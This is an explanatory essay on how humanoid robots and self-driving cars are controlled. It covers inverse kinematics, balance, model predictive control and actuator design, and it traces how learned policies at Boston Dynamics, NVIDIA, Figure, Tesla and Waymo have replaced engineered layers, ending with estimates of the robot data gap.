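The planner starts with a laser scan of the terrain and discards anything too steep. A human operator then clicks on the surfaces that look walkable, and the software grows an obstacle-free region around each click. Next, an optimiser assigns every footstep to a region while keeping each step within the legs' reach. A plan of 12 steps over 10 regions has roughly 3 × 10²⁶ combinations. The solver can discard nearly all of them without examining them by proving that whole groups are worse than a plan it already has.

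A position for a hand or foot is no use to the motors until software has turned it into joint angles, which is the job of inverse kinematics. A flat arm with two links is the simplest case. Let the upper arm have length L₁ and the forearm L₂, and let the hand's target be x metres forward of the shoulder and y metres above it. The elbow angle β and the shoulder angle α are then

cos β = (x² + y² − L₁² − L₂²) / (2L₁L₂)

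α = atan2(y, x) − atan2(L₂ sin β, L₁ + L₂ cos β)

where atan2(y, x) is the angle of the direction from the shoulder to the point (x, y). If both links are 30 cm long and the target is 30 cm forward and 30 cm up, cos β is 0. The elbow can bend 90 degrees upwards with the upper arm level, or 90 degrees the other way with the upper arm vertical. Software has to choose between them. If the formula gives a cosine above 1, the target is out of reach. Just inside that limit, the arm behaves badly: pulling the hand back 1 cm from full stretch takes a 21-degree bend of the elbow.

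Real arms are harder to position. It takes six numbers to specify a hand's position and orientation, and the first Atlas arms had exactly six joints, with none to spare. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, who also competed with an Atlas, report that they often could not find a reasonable arm position. A seventh joint helped a great deal, as did planning with the whole body. But with seven joints, infinitely many combinations of joint angles can give the same hand position and orientation, and the team found it hard to tune the software to reach the target without swinging the arm wildly.

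### Keeping the pressure under the foot

The ground pushes up on the whole sole of a foot, but for calculation a single force at one point can stand in for all of it. Roboticists call this point the centre of pressure or, on flat ground, the zero-moment point. If the robot's centre of mass stays at a constant height and its limbs add no spin, the point lies at

p = x − (h/g) ẍ

where x is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, ẍ its horizontal acceleration, h its height and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The ground can push but not pull, so p has to stay inside the outline of the foot, or of both feet together when both are down. A motion that would need p to lie outside the outline tips the robot over.

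Suppose the robot's centre of mass is 1 metre up and directly over the ankle, and the foot extends 15 cm in front of the ankle and 10 cm behind. The robot can accelerate its body backwards at most at about 1.5 m/s² by pressing on its toes, and forwards at most at about 1 m/s² by pressing on its heel. If recovering from a shove requires more than that, the robot has to take a step or swing its arms.

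The MIT software draws a path for p through the planned footsteps. It then uses the linear quadratic regulator, a standard result of control theory, to compute a penalty for each deviation from the plan, based on its effect later in the walk. At every instant, the whole-body controller minimises this penalty together with errors in the motion of the feet and pelvis. The solution must also obey the equations of motion, keep the feet from slipping and stay within the joints' torque limits. For Atlas on two feet, this problem has 90 unknowns, and the computer solves it in about 0.2 milliseconds by starting from the limits that applied a moment earlier.

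At the bottom is the joint loop. The textbook version is the proportional-derivative (PD) law:

τ = K_p (q_d − q) + K_d (q̇_d − q̇)

Here τ is the motor's torque, q is the measured joint angle, q_d is the desired angle, and the dots mark the corresponding speeds. The gain K_p acts like a spring pulling the joint to its target, and K_d acts like a damper that prevents overshoot. If K_p is 200 N·m per radian and K_d is 10 N·m per radian per second, a joint that is 0.1 radians short of a fixed target and moving toward it at 0.5 radians per second gets a torque of 200 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.5 = 15 N·m.

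Kuindersma and colleagues used this law to set desired accelerations for the feet and pelvis. For the valves, they used a variant that corrects errors in torque and speed. This variant placed the limbs precisely but made the joints stiff. On loose rubble, they gave up some precision by dropping the speed term at the ankles so that the feet could tilt to fit the ground. The Florida institute IHMC, which competed with another Atlas, used position control for the arms and a mix of torque and speed control elsewhere, since not every joint can track a commanded force well.

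### Predicting the next moments

The whole-body controller finds the best command for the current instant only. Model predictive control (MPC) also works out the next few moments. In its simplest form, it finds the commands u₀, u₁, … that minimise

Σ [ Q (x_{k+1} − r_{k+1})² + R u_k² ], summed from k = 0 to H − 1

subject to these constraints:

- x₀ is the state the robot has just measured.
- x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), so each predicted state follows from the last one by the physical model f.
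- u_min ≤ u_k ≤ u_max, the limits of the motors.
- |F_t| ≤ μF_n and F_n ≥ 0, so the sideways force F_t on a foot stays within what friction allows, given the friction coefficient μ and the downward load F_n.

In the sum, x_k is the predicted state at step k, r_k is the target state at that step, and H is the number of steps predicted. The weights Q and R set the penalties for missing the target and for pushing hard. On a real robot, x and u are long lists of numbers, and the squares become weighted sums. The robot carries out only u₀, then measures its state again and re-solves the whole problem, which makes MPC a form of feedback.

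*Online Hierarchical Optimization for Humanoid Control* (2018), a Carnegie Mellon thesis, describes adding such a layer to an Atlas after the contest, between the long-range plan and the whole-body controller. The robot could then keep walking through strong disturbances. Boston Dynamics also built its later controllers around MPC. According to the company's *Flipping the Script with Atlas*, engineers computed each jump, vault and backflip in advance and stored it in a library. During a run, a depth camera taking 15 frames a second located the boxes, and MPC adjusted the robot's forces, posture and timing to fit them. The same stored jump could therefore work from a 40 cm platform or a 52 cm one. MPC could not take Atlas from a fast jog into a backflip, so the library still limited what the robot could do.

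A simple model f leaves things out, and a detailed one may take too long to solve. Boston Dynamics' *Picking Up Momentum* says Atlas's parkour controller treated the robot as little more than a single mass with rotational inertia. For carrying and throwing, the company modelled every joint and the object as well. When Atlas picked up a 7.5 kg plank, the controller accounted for the weight from the start, rather than reacting only after the plank had pulled the robot off balance. The post says that Atlas usually falls over when the model is wrong. It doesn't say how often the controller runs.

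### Gears, springs and legs

Mechanical design can make all of this easier or much harder. Electric motors work best spinning fast, while joints turn slowly, so designers put gears between them. With a gear ratio of N, the motor turns N times for each turn of the joint, and the torque goes up by a factor of N, minus friction losses. The motor's apparent inertia at the joint goes up by N², because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed. When the joint turns at speed ω, a rotor of inertia I turns at Nω and has energy ½I(Nω)². This equals ½(N²I)ω², the energy of a rotor with inertia N²I turning at the joint's speed.

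Gear ratios of 100 or more are common, according to Northwestern University's *Actuation, Gearing, and Friction*. At a ratio of 100, a small rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² has an effective inertia of 1 kg·m² at the joint, the same as a 4 kg weight on the end of a half-metre rod. At a ratio of 6, its effective inertia is 0.0036 kg·m².

The lecture notes in Poonawala Lab's *Actuation* explain that in a factory arm with gear ratios of about 50 to 200, the motors' inertia is much larger than the arm's. The joints therefore hardly disturb one another, and a separate PD control law for each works well. Sim and Ramos point out that friction in such joints also holds the arm up when the power is off.

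They also consider these drives unsuitable for legs. When a running foot hits the floor, the impact has to spin up that apparently heavy rotor through the gear teeth, and friction makes the force of the ground hard to measure at the motor. One remedy is a spring between the gears and the joint. The spring softens the impact, and its stretch can be used to measure the force, but it also delays the motor's push. Another remedy is a large motor with little gearing, usually a ratio below 10. Better software cannot change a gear ratio, just as it cannot change the width of a gripper. *Optimal Actuator Design*, from MIT's Biomimetic Robotics Lab, describes a trade-off between motor size and gearbox size, and favours minimal gearing for the lab's four-legged Cheetah. *Proprioceptive Actuator Design in the MIT Cheetah*, by Wensing, Wang and colleagues, explains the design, which controls force at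 the joint. *Proprioceptive Actuation Design for Dynamic Legged locomotion*, by Kim and Wensing, reports that it absorbed impacts about as well as designs with springs. The robot ran at up to 13 mph and controlled its footfalls even when a foot touched the ground for only 85 milliseconds.

### Why a slow model cannot balance a robot

If the centre of pressure stays at zero, the balance formula becomes ẍ = (g/h) x. This equation describes an inverted pendulum, like a broom balanced on a palm. The further it leans, the harder gravity pulls it over. Its time constant is T = √(h/g), or about 0.32 seconds for a height of 1 metre.

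A robot can be upright but already moving too fast to stop, so engineers judge the risk of falling from both position and speed. They combine the two in the capture point, x + Tẋ, which is roughly where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. The pendulum equation implies that, if nothing corrects it, the capture point's distance from the centre of pressure grows by a factor of e^(t/T) in t seconds.

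| Time without a correction | Growth of the error |
|---|---|
| 1.25 milliseconds (one cycle at 800 a second) | 0.4% |
| 10 milliseconds | 3% |
| 0.8 seconds | About 12-fold |
| 3 seconds | About 12,000-fold |

When a controller reacts within 10 milliseconds, the error has barely grown since it was measured. In the 3 seconds a reasoning model might take to answer, an error of a hundredth of a millimetre would grow to 12 cm, most of the way to the toes in the earlier example. A more intelligent model would have the same problem, because no sensor on Atlas could have measured the original error that finely.

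The argument applies to slow models but not to a small network that runs hundreds of times a second. A slow model can also direct a robot if something faster keeps the robot upright. The human operators in the DARPA contest worked this way. During a drilling task, Atkeson and colleagues' Atlas began to push itself over. Their software tracked a version of the capture point corrected for outside forces, detected the problem and froze the motion, which gave the operator time to rescue the robot manually. Boston Dynamics kept a similar division when it gave Atlas a learned policy, in a project led by Kuindersma and Tedrake (RoboticsTomorrow, *AI-Powered Robot by Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute*, 2025). The network ran about every 0.8 seconds and sent its targets through the teleoperation interface, which was built on top of MPC. A robot like this counts as "network plus software"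 only if the fast layer came with the robot.

### Where the approach worked and where it broke

Layered control made Atlas precise. With laser correction, Kuindersma and colleagues kept position errors within 2 cm over walks of about ten minutes. Their Atlas walked at 0.40 metres a second, about 13 times as fast as with its supplied controller, and placed its feet at least as accurately. Atkeson and colleagues' Atlas did not fall in the finals and performed almost identically on both days, though the team had chosen to go slowly.

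Control theory can also offer proofs, which learned policies rarely come with. For example, the linear quadratic regulator provably brings errors back to zero for a linear model without force limits. The survey *Optimization-Based Control for Dynamic Legged Robots*, by Wensing, Posa and colleagues, adds that physics-based models carry over well to unforeseen situations, but that a guarantee is only as reliable as the model behind it. A proof also doesn't rule out bugs in the code, which caused falls or other trouble for three leading Atlas teams despite long testing on replicas of the course.

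The contest showed how narrow some of the models were. The winning team had trouble because a drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another team's robot fell because its software misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm. Atlas's later parkour also depended on preparation, as Boston Dynamics gave the robot an approximate map of the obstacles and the stunts to do at each one. If someone moved a box half a metre, Atlas found it, but if the box was too far away, it stopped. According to Boston Dynamics, Atlas performed its dance routine entirely blind.

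Contact was the harder problem, because the equations change every time a foot, hand or knee touches something or lets go. Ten possible contacts allow 1,024 combinations at any moment. Wensing and colleagues say engineers often get around this by fixing the order of contacts in advance, which fails when the robot touches something unplanned. In a rehearsal, an Atlas robot was sidestepping through a doorway when the cage protecting its head caught on the frame. Even expected contacts made the computed commands jump, so Atkeson and colleagues had to blend the constraints gradually to stop the robot from shaking.

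No team in the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals used the stair railings, although holding on would have made a fall less likely. IHMC avoided them partly because its robot's wrist force sensors were faulty and its arms had a lot of friction. IHMC's researchers also noted in ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* that extra contacts complicate the mathematics, even when they make the task mechanically easier.

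This problem is especially severe with soft objects. Boston Dynamics considers rope, cloth and car tyres extremely difficult to handle with traditional programming. Six numbers can specify a rigid box's position and orientation, but a crumpled tablecloth might need thousands, which change whenever the gripper touches it. An MPC controller would have to predict those changes many times a second from camera images that don't show the inside of the folds.

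## Which parts of robot and vehicle engineering has learning replaced?

Learning has replaced several of the layers that engineers wrote for the older Atlas, but the replaced layers differ from machine to machine. On some humanoid robots, a network now does the balancing. On Atlas, a network now chooses where the hands and feet should go, while model predictive control (MPC) still keeps the robot upright. In some cars, a network does nearly everything between the cameras and the steering. All of this evidence is about physical generality, and most of it comes from teams testing their own systems.

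### Learning to walk in simulation

A two-legged robot generally needs practice as well as demonstrations to learn to balance, but repeated falls soon break it. Researchers therefore train the policy in a physics simulator and then copy it onto the real robot, a method called sim-to-real transfer.

The training method is reinforcement learning. At each step t, the simulator computes a reward r_t, which might be high for moving at the requested speed and low for jerky joints. The policy starts out acting almost at random, and the training procedure makes actions more likely if they led to more reward. It maximises the expected value of

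Σ γ^t r_t, summed over the steps of a run

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a reward two seconds ahead counts 37% as much as an immediate one. A stumble that leads to a fall two seconds later therefore still lowers the score.

No simulator matches the real robot exactly, and a policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors. Engineers usually address this with domain randomisation, in which they vary friction, masses and other physical quantities between simulated runs and push the simulated robot at random moments. A policy that works on thousands of slightly different simulated robots will probably work on the real one too. However, a policy trained for both ice and rubber may make the robot walk more cautiously than the actual floor requires.

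Randomisation helps less when the simulator leaves something out. ANYmal, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich, has springs in its joints, which along with the electronics delay the motors' torque in ways that are hard to model by hand. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues recorded the real joints for a few minutes and trained a small network to predict each joint's torque from its recent position errors and speeds. They added this network to the simulator and trained the walking policy there. The real ANYmal then ran 25% faster than its previous record and could get up after a fall. A policy trained with idealised motors made the real legs shake violently.

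A year later, in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues took ANYmal outdoors without cameras. They first trained a "teacher" policy that received the exact shape and slipperiness of the simulated ground. They then trained a "student" to choose the same actions using only recent readings from the joints and the inertial sensor. Those readings contain clues about the ground, since a foot that lands early has probably hit something. The student walked through mud, snow, rubble and running water, none of which were in the simulator. The controller still used a hand-written generator of rhythmic foot movements, which the network adjusted, and inverse kinematics to turn foot positions into joint angles.

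ASAP, a later framework from Carnegie Mellon and NVIDIA, extends the learned correction from single motors to a whole humanoid. The robot performs its movements, a network learns how they differ from the simulated ones, and training continues in the corrected simulator. According to CMU Robotics Institute's *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility*, the method significantly reduced tracking errors in movements such as jumping, kicking and squatting.

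These projects still use the equations of motion, but they solve them in a simulator during training. An MPC controller solves them on the robot many times a second, so its model has to be simple. In reinforcement learning, the simulator's model can be more detailed because the detail only adds computing time before the robot is used, and the trained policy is a network that needs no solver. This partly supports Brooks's claim that human knowledge moves elsewhere instead of disappearing. But engineers can reuse a general physics simulator for any robot whose dimensions and masses they know, much as they reuse a tokeniser for any kind of text.

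### One controller for many movements

Early learned controllers needed a new reward for each behaviour, because a reward for walking forward doesn't teach a robot to dance or get up off the floor. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) replaced these rewards with a single task, motion tracking, which rewards a simulated robot for matching a recorded human movement frame by frame. The NVIDIA team started with about 700 hours of motion capture and removed movements their robot could not carry out, including climbing stairs and sitting, which left 611 hours. Training the largest version took seven days on 128 graphics processors.

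A network with 42 million parameters failed 0.4% of the time in simulation on kinds of movement that were absent from the training data, compared with 2.0% for a network with 1.2 million. On a real Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, the controller completed 123 of 124 movements, with one attempt at each. The position error of the feet nearly doubled, from 29 mm in simulation to 54 mm on the real robot, while that of the upper body hardly changed. The simulator was apparently least accurate where the robot touches something.

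SONIC's network outputs target joint angles, and a proportional-derivative (PD) loop at each joint converts them into motor torque. Because the loop acts like a spring, a network can also use it to control force. With a gain of 200 N·m per radian, setting a joint's target 0.1 radians past the angle at which the arm touches a table makes the joint apply 20 N·m of torque once the arm is at rest.

SONIC beat several other learned controllers. The comparison shows that training one network on many movements works better than the earlier learned methods, but not whether it works better than a well-tuned MPC controller on the same robot.

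*Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which also used the G1, compared the effects of more simulated practice and more recorded movements to copy. Using more processors and longer practice runs together helped a great deal. Tripling the recordings from a single collection made little difference, because the extra ones mostly showed the same kinds of movement. Adding other collections improved results substantially on test movements from new sources but hardly at all on those from the original source. Bigger networks brought diminishing returns.

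These results suggest that whole-body control improves with more computing and more varied data, but that a controller may not generalise far beyond the movements it was trained on. Zeng and colleagues think a model trained only on walking is unlikely to perform a cartwheel.

### Fast but blind

Humanoid robots have also become much faster. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the best 100-metre time in 2025 was 21.50 seconds, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026). Understanding AI (2026) also gives a time of more than 20 seconds, although Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) gives "over 12 seconds". In the final on 26 August 2026, the robot Tiangong Ultra finished in 8.64 seconds (Live Science, *Faster than Usain Bolt?*), compared with Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58 seconds.

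The time depends on legs, motors and software together, so it doesn't show how much learning contributed. A sprint also tests very little besides speed. The day before the final, a robot that ran 8.86 seconds hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell with sparks flying from its waist, according to ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026). Dennis Hong, a mechanical engineer at UCLA, said the fall raised more meaningful questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, recognise unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

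Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of robotics and one of the leaders of the SONIC project, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem, according to Hindustan Times. A robot trained in simulation is like a gymnast performing a practised routine blindfolded, which looks impressive until an unexpected kerb, wall or child gets in the way. SONIC's controller receives joint readings, the body's rotation, the direction of gravity, its own recent actions and the movement to copy, but no images. Zeng and colleagues' controller receives no images either. With either controller, another part of the system has to choose a movement that avoids the kerb.

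Fan's objection is weaker for small surprises. ANYmal crossed rubble without cameras because it could sense the ground and adjust. But touch detects an obstacle only on contact, which is too late if the obstacle is a child. Engineers can add random kerbs to the simulator, but only if they anticipate the need for them. Robot makers are therefore also trying world models that generate whole scenes for training, although these struggle with situations outside their own training data.

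Most jobs would be harder for a robot than gymnastics, even if it had good eyesight. Brian Machado, chief executive of the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler because "the floor doesn't do anything." A bag of crisps, by contrast, changes shape when a robot grips it.

### Learned control of the whole body

In 2025, Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute trained a policy, which they call a Large Behavior Model, that lets the Atlas robot handle objects and take steps. The policy takes images from the head cameras, readings of the robot's joints and posture, and an instruction in ordinary language. It outputs positions for the gripper joints and neck, and poses for the torso, both hands and both feet. The network has 450 million parameters and controls the robot 30 times a second.

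Each time the network runs, it gradually turns random numbers into a plausible sequence of 48 actions covering 1.6 seconds. Atlas usually carries out the first 24 before the network runs again with newer images. Because the network also predicts when each action should happen, engineers can speed up the movement after training. Boston Dynamics found that moving at 1.5 to 2 times the speed of the human demonstrations usually did little harm to performance.

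During demonstrations, an operator wears a virtual-reality headset and trackers, and model predictive control (MPC) keeps Atlas balanced and stops its limbs from colliding as it follows the operator's movements. The learned policy later acts through the same interface, so it doesn't have to learn to balance the robot. It does choose where to put the feet, which a footstep planner and a human operator did for the older Atlas.

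Learning helped most with the soft objects that MPC handles badly. On a test stand with only Atlas's upper body, a single policy tied rope and spread out a tablecloth. Early policies did not react properly when a part fell on the floor or a bin lid closed. The engineers added these reactions by recording demonstrations of how to recover and retraining the network, without changing any algorithm. But Boston Dynamics gives no success rates for these tasks, and in the longest demonstration a new language prompt starts each of the three stages.

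Figure, a California company, replaced the balancing layer as well. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a network called System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code. The network has 10 million parameters and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it in more than 200,000 parallel simulations, using over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. The line count comes from the company itself, which doesn't say how much control code remains, so it is impossible to tell what share of the engineering learning has replaced.

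Above System 0, a second network called System 1 turns camera images, touch readings and joint readings into joint targets 200 times a second. A third, System 2, interprets the scene and the instructions more slowly. People decided on the three parts and their speeds, though Figure describes the whole as "a single neural system". The division resembles the one in the older Atlas software, and both exist because a slow model can't keep a robot upright. In Figure's system, learning seems to have replaced the contents of the layers but not the division into layers.

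In Figure's demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions without human help. It closed a drawer with its hip because its hands were full. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rates or number of attempts, that the dishes were plastic, and that nobody knows how the robot would perform in a different kitchen.

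Luo and colleagues published trial counts for a similar arrangement, in which a vision-language-action model (VLA) directed SONIC. The VLA sent SONIC a compact code for each movement, and the robot succeeded in 75% of attempts on average across five tasks. In six out of ten trials of the hardest task, it picked up a drink can, carried it to a bin, opened the lid by stepping on the pedal and threw the can in. When the VLA had to send explicit body poses instead, the success rate on that task was zero. Both layers were learned, but the system depended on a person choosing a good interface between them.

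| Layer | Older Atlas | Atlas with a Large Behavior Model | SONIC with a VLA | Helix 02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets for hands and feet | Planners and a human operator | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Balance and coordination | Optimisation with a physical model | MPC | Learned | Learned |
| Joint loop | Engineered | Engineered | PD control | Not stated |

### Cars

Driving is a larger test of end-to-end learning, because the systems are already on public roads. Cars are easier to learn on than humanoids. People drive millions of them every day, so companies can collect examples from ordinary driving. A driving network only has to output steering and acceleration, and the car won't fall over if the software responds late. Cars are also meant to avoid touching things, so the network doesn't have to manage contact, which is the hardest part of handling objects.

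The older design for self-driving cars was a pipeline of separate modules that located the car on a detailed map, detected other road users, predicted where they would go, planned a path and turned that path into steering and braking. As with robots, engineers could not write rules for every rare situation.

Tesla switched to an end-to-end design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez's *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a single network replaced all the software between the camera input and the vehicle's actuators, including thousands of lines of rule-based C++. The London company Wayve also builds its driving software around end-to-end learning.

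Companies commonly train such systems first to imitate good human drivers, then use reinforcement learning to improve their behaviour in rare or dangerous situations, many of them simulated. Developers can also use the moments when a human driver takes over as training data. These corrections resemble those in DAgger, Ross and colleagues' remedy for compounding errors, because they show the right action in a situation that the car's own driving led to. Attentive drivers across a fleet can supply them, so companies don't have to pay experts to label the data.

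Waymo has kept more structure. Its cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and they operate within fixed areas that the company expands in stages. Nebot and Berrio Perez put the cost of the hardware at about ten times that of a comparable Tesla.

The learned parts of Wayve's and Waymo's systems have become more alike. Both companies train with world models, according to Hindustan Times. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes a large model that can be trained end to end but also represents road users and the road layout explicitly. A separate layer can then check the model's proposed path. This is a compromise between modular and end-to-end designs, because the modules remain visible but training adjusts them together. The main remaining differences are the sensors, the restricted operating areas and the independent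 checks.

Waymo began commercial driverless rides in Austin, Texas, in March 2025. Tesla followed that June with a small fleet of camera-only robotaxis, which had a safety driver in the passenger seat and remote operators watching. Private Tesla owners use a supervised version and must be ready to take over at any time.

The best published safety evidence is for Waymo. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The data end in January 2025, so they don't cover the latest software. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe Tesla's early results in Austin as strong. But results from miles with a safety driver or an attentive owner reflect both the car and the person, so they can't be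 compared directly with results from driverless miles.

Both companies have also had trouble with regulators over basic traffic rules. In October 2025, the US road safety agency began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports of cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. More structure evidently doesn't guarantee that a car obeys a rule that is easy to write down.

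Waymo's record shows that a machine can drive more safely than people within a limited area, and that much of its software can be learned. It doesn't show whether the extra structure accounts for that safety, since Waymo also has more sensors and chooses where to operate. Driving is also only one skill, and cars differ little from model to model, so success at it is only modest evidence that machines can handle physical tasks in general.

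### What engineers still do for each robot

A trained model usually needs more work before it can run on a new robot. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. The first part is connecting the model's plans to the robot's skills. The next is calibration, which includes aligning the cameras with the arm and making sure the controller interprets the model's commands correctly, since a command to move the hand slightly forward can produce a different speed or pressure on another robot. The remaining parts are managing contact and force, and stopping safely and recovering from failures.

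Domae and colleagues conclude that nobody yet has a clear account of which of these jobs disappear as models and datasets grow, but their survey does suggest a rough order.

| Work | Effect of larger models and more data so far |
|---|---|
| Understanding the scene and the instruction | Shrinks most, because knowledge from web text and images applies to any robot |
| Matching commands to the new body | Shrinks partly, especially if the model receives a description of the robot's joints |
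| Contact and force | Little clear reduction, because grip, friction and controller response differ between robots |
| Safe stopping and recovery | Unknown, because few researchers have made it their main target |

Adapting a model to a new robot, the second row, still takes a lot of work. OpenVLA, a widely used open vision-language-action model, needs 10 to 150 demonstrations on the new robot. Track2Act, which predicts how points on an object should move, needed 400 teleoperated runs on its target robot to train a correction policy. Goals such as "lift the cup" transfer easily between robots, but a gripper with a different number of fingers may need a different grasp.

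The last row has the least evidence behind it. Three researchers sorted 21 groups of methods by where most of the remaining work lay, and their final map had none under safety and recovery. Scaling may still help there. As more robots fail and recover, developers could train on the recordings, as Boston Dynamics did with its recovery demonstrations. The sorting also involved a good deal of judgement, as all three researchers agreed on where the remaining work lay for only 10 of the 21 groups.

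Both G1 projects kept PD control in their joint loops, and SONIC used gain settings from earlier work. These loops are a smaller obstacle than they may seem, because a joint loop is simple and fast and often comes with the robot, so it fits within "network plus software". Learning could probably replace it, but there may be little reason to do so.

Simulators are harder to classify. The same physics software works for many robots, but someone has to describe each new robot's body in it, including its masses, joint limits and motors. Learned actuator models and ASAP reduce hand-tuning but need recordings from the real machine. If the manufacturer supplies an accurate description, a user can treat it as part of the product. A team building its own robot has to do this engineering itself, so its result belongs under "network plus engineering".

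Safety is the strongest reason to keep engineered parts for now. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally addressed safety and that SONIC may lose its balance in very dynamic movements. A separate program can slow or stop a robot arm without any information about its task, so engineers can test the program thoroughly. A factory arm can usually stop safely where it is, but a humanoid that freezes mid-step will fall, so its emergency stop has to include balancing.

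Published success rates seldom show how much people helped the robot. When Domae and colleagues examined nine groups of methods in detail, they couldn't find counts of safety stops, interventions or recoveries for seven of them. If researchers stepped in to prevent accidents or reset the robot after failures, a high success rate may partly reflect their work.

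## Can more data give robots general manual skill?

Learned policies could take over balance and walking because a simulator can supply nearly all the practice a walking robot needs. Practice at handling objects is harder to get, because simulators model contact poorly and hardly anyone recorded what a robot's joints do while it folds a towel until companies began paying people to do it. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, estimates that robots are about 100,000 years of data behind language models. If robots need that much, "network plus software" is a long way off for manual work. The estimate doesn't apply to work done through a computer.

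### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial in Science Robotics, Goldberg (2025) says a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images that companies use to train large vision-language models. The largest robot dataset he knew of for training such models held about one year of recordings and had taken nearly a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much robot data as the vision-language models are trained on would take 100,000 years.

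The editorial gives no word count or reading speed. It mentions "commonly-accepted metrics" and cites a post on X by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. Ordinary assumptions lead to about the same answer, though. *Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose* (2026), a blog essay, puts the training set of a frontier language model at roughly 15 trillion tokens. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. The calculation then has three steps:

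- 15 trillion tokens ÷ 1.3 tokens per word = 11.5 trillion words
- 11.5 trillion words ÷ 300 words a minute = 38 billion minutes
- 38 billion minutes ÷ 526,000 minutes a year = about 73,000 years

A person reading 220 words a minute without stopping would need almost exactly 100,000 years, and one reading at that speed for eight hours a day would need 300,000.

Robot datasets are tiny by comparison. DROID, a research dataset recorded in hundreds of different scenes, contains 350 hours, according to *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026). Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours to train its first model, π0, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* on the robotics blog It Can Think. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours within a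 year. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has 200,000 hours from machines that sort parcels.

| Data | Hours | Length if played without a break |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | About two weeks |
| Training data for π0 | 10,000 | 1.1 years |
| Scale AI's collection | Over 100,000 | Over 11 years |
| Ambi Robotics' parcel sorters | 200,000 | 23 years |
| Text for a language model, read at 300 words a minute | 640 million | 73,000 years |

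The size of the gap therefore depends on which robot data count. The abstract of Goldberg's November 2025 talk, *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”*, describes a gap of "100,000x" and also mentions Ambi's 200,000 hours. If those hours count, the gap is only about 4,400-fold. But Ambi's recordings are nearly all of parcels, so a robot is unlikely to learn cooking from them.

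### What the comparison leaves out

Goldberg's extrapolation assumes that people keep collecting data at the same rate. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he points out that eight hours of remote operation yield just eight hours of data. That is true of one robot, but 10,000 robots working round the clock would record 100,000 years of data in ten years. Factories already had more than four million industrial arms in 2023, though most of them repeat the same few movements, so a second year of recordings adds very little to the first.

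Reading time is also an odd unit for comparing text with video. *It Can Think* compares them in tokens instead. The author counts each camera frame as one useful token, because successive frames look nearly the same, and assumes ten frames a second. At that rate, a robot running without a break would need about 6,300 years to match the 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2, an older language model. The author raises this to 70,000 years to allow for downtime and wasted recordings. Sharing the work among 1,000 robots cuts that to 70 years, and the author divides by 10 for simulated data and by another 10 for human video to reach 0.7 years, at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars.

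The 70,000 years match Goldberg's number only by accident, because Llama 2's training set is much smaller than the one in the calculation above. With 15 trillion tokens, the same method gives about five years instead of 0.7. The divisions also assume that simulation and human video each teach something the other doesn't. The author admits that this assumption may be false if the hard part is the contact between the gripper and the object.

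Valuing the frames differently changes the result even more. A model usually turns an image into hundreds of tokens. If each image counts as 200 useful tokens, a single robot would take about 240 years to collect 15 trillion. Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* reports that Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, puts the gap between his company's data and the datasets used to train models on images and text together at between ten and a hundred times. It adds that 30 frames of a gripper creeping towards a cup contain much less information than 30 tokens of text. Nobody has measured how much less, so estimates of the gap can differ by a factor of a thousand even when none of them contains a mistake.

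It is also unknown whether robots need as much data as language models do. They might need less, since a person can learn to cook, sew and change a tyre within twenty years. Evolution gave people a head start, but web data also give vision-language-action models one. Goldberg expects robots to need more, because movement has more dimensions than language. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an object has six degrees of freedom and a hand with fingers has about twenty. If each of the twenty can take ten values, the hand has 10²⁰ possible positions. Language, by contrast, is a one-dimensional sequence of words from a vocabulary of about 20,000.

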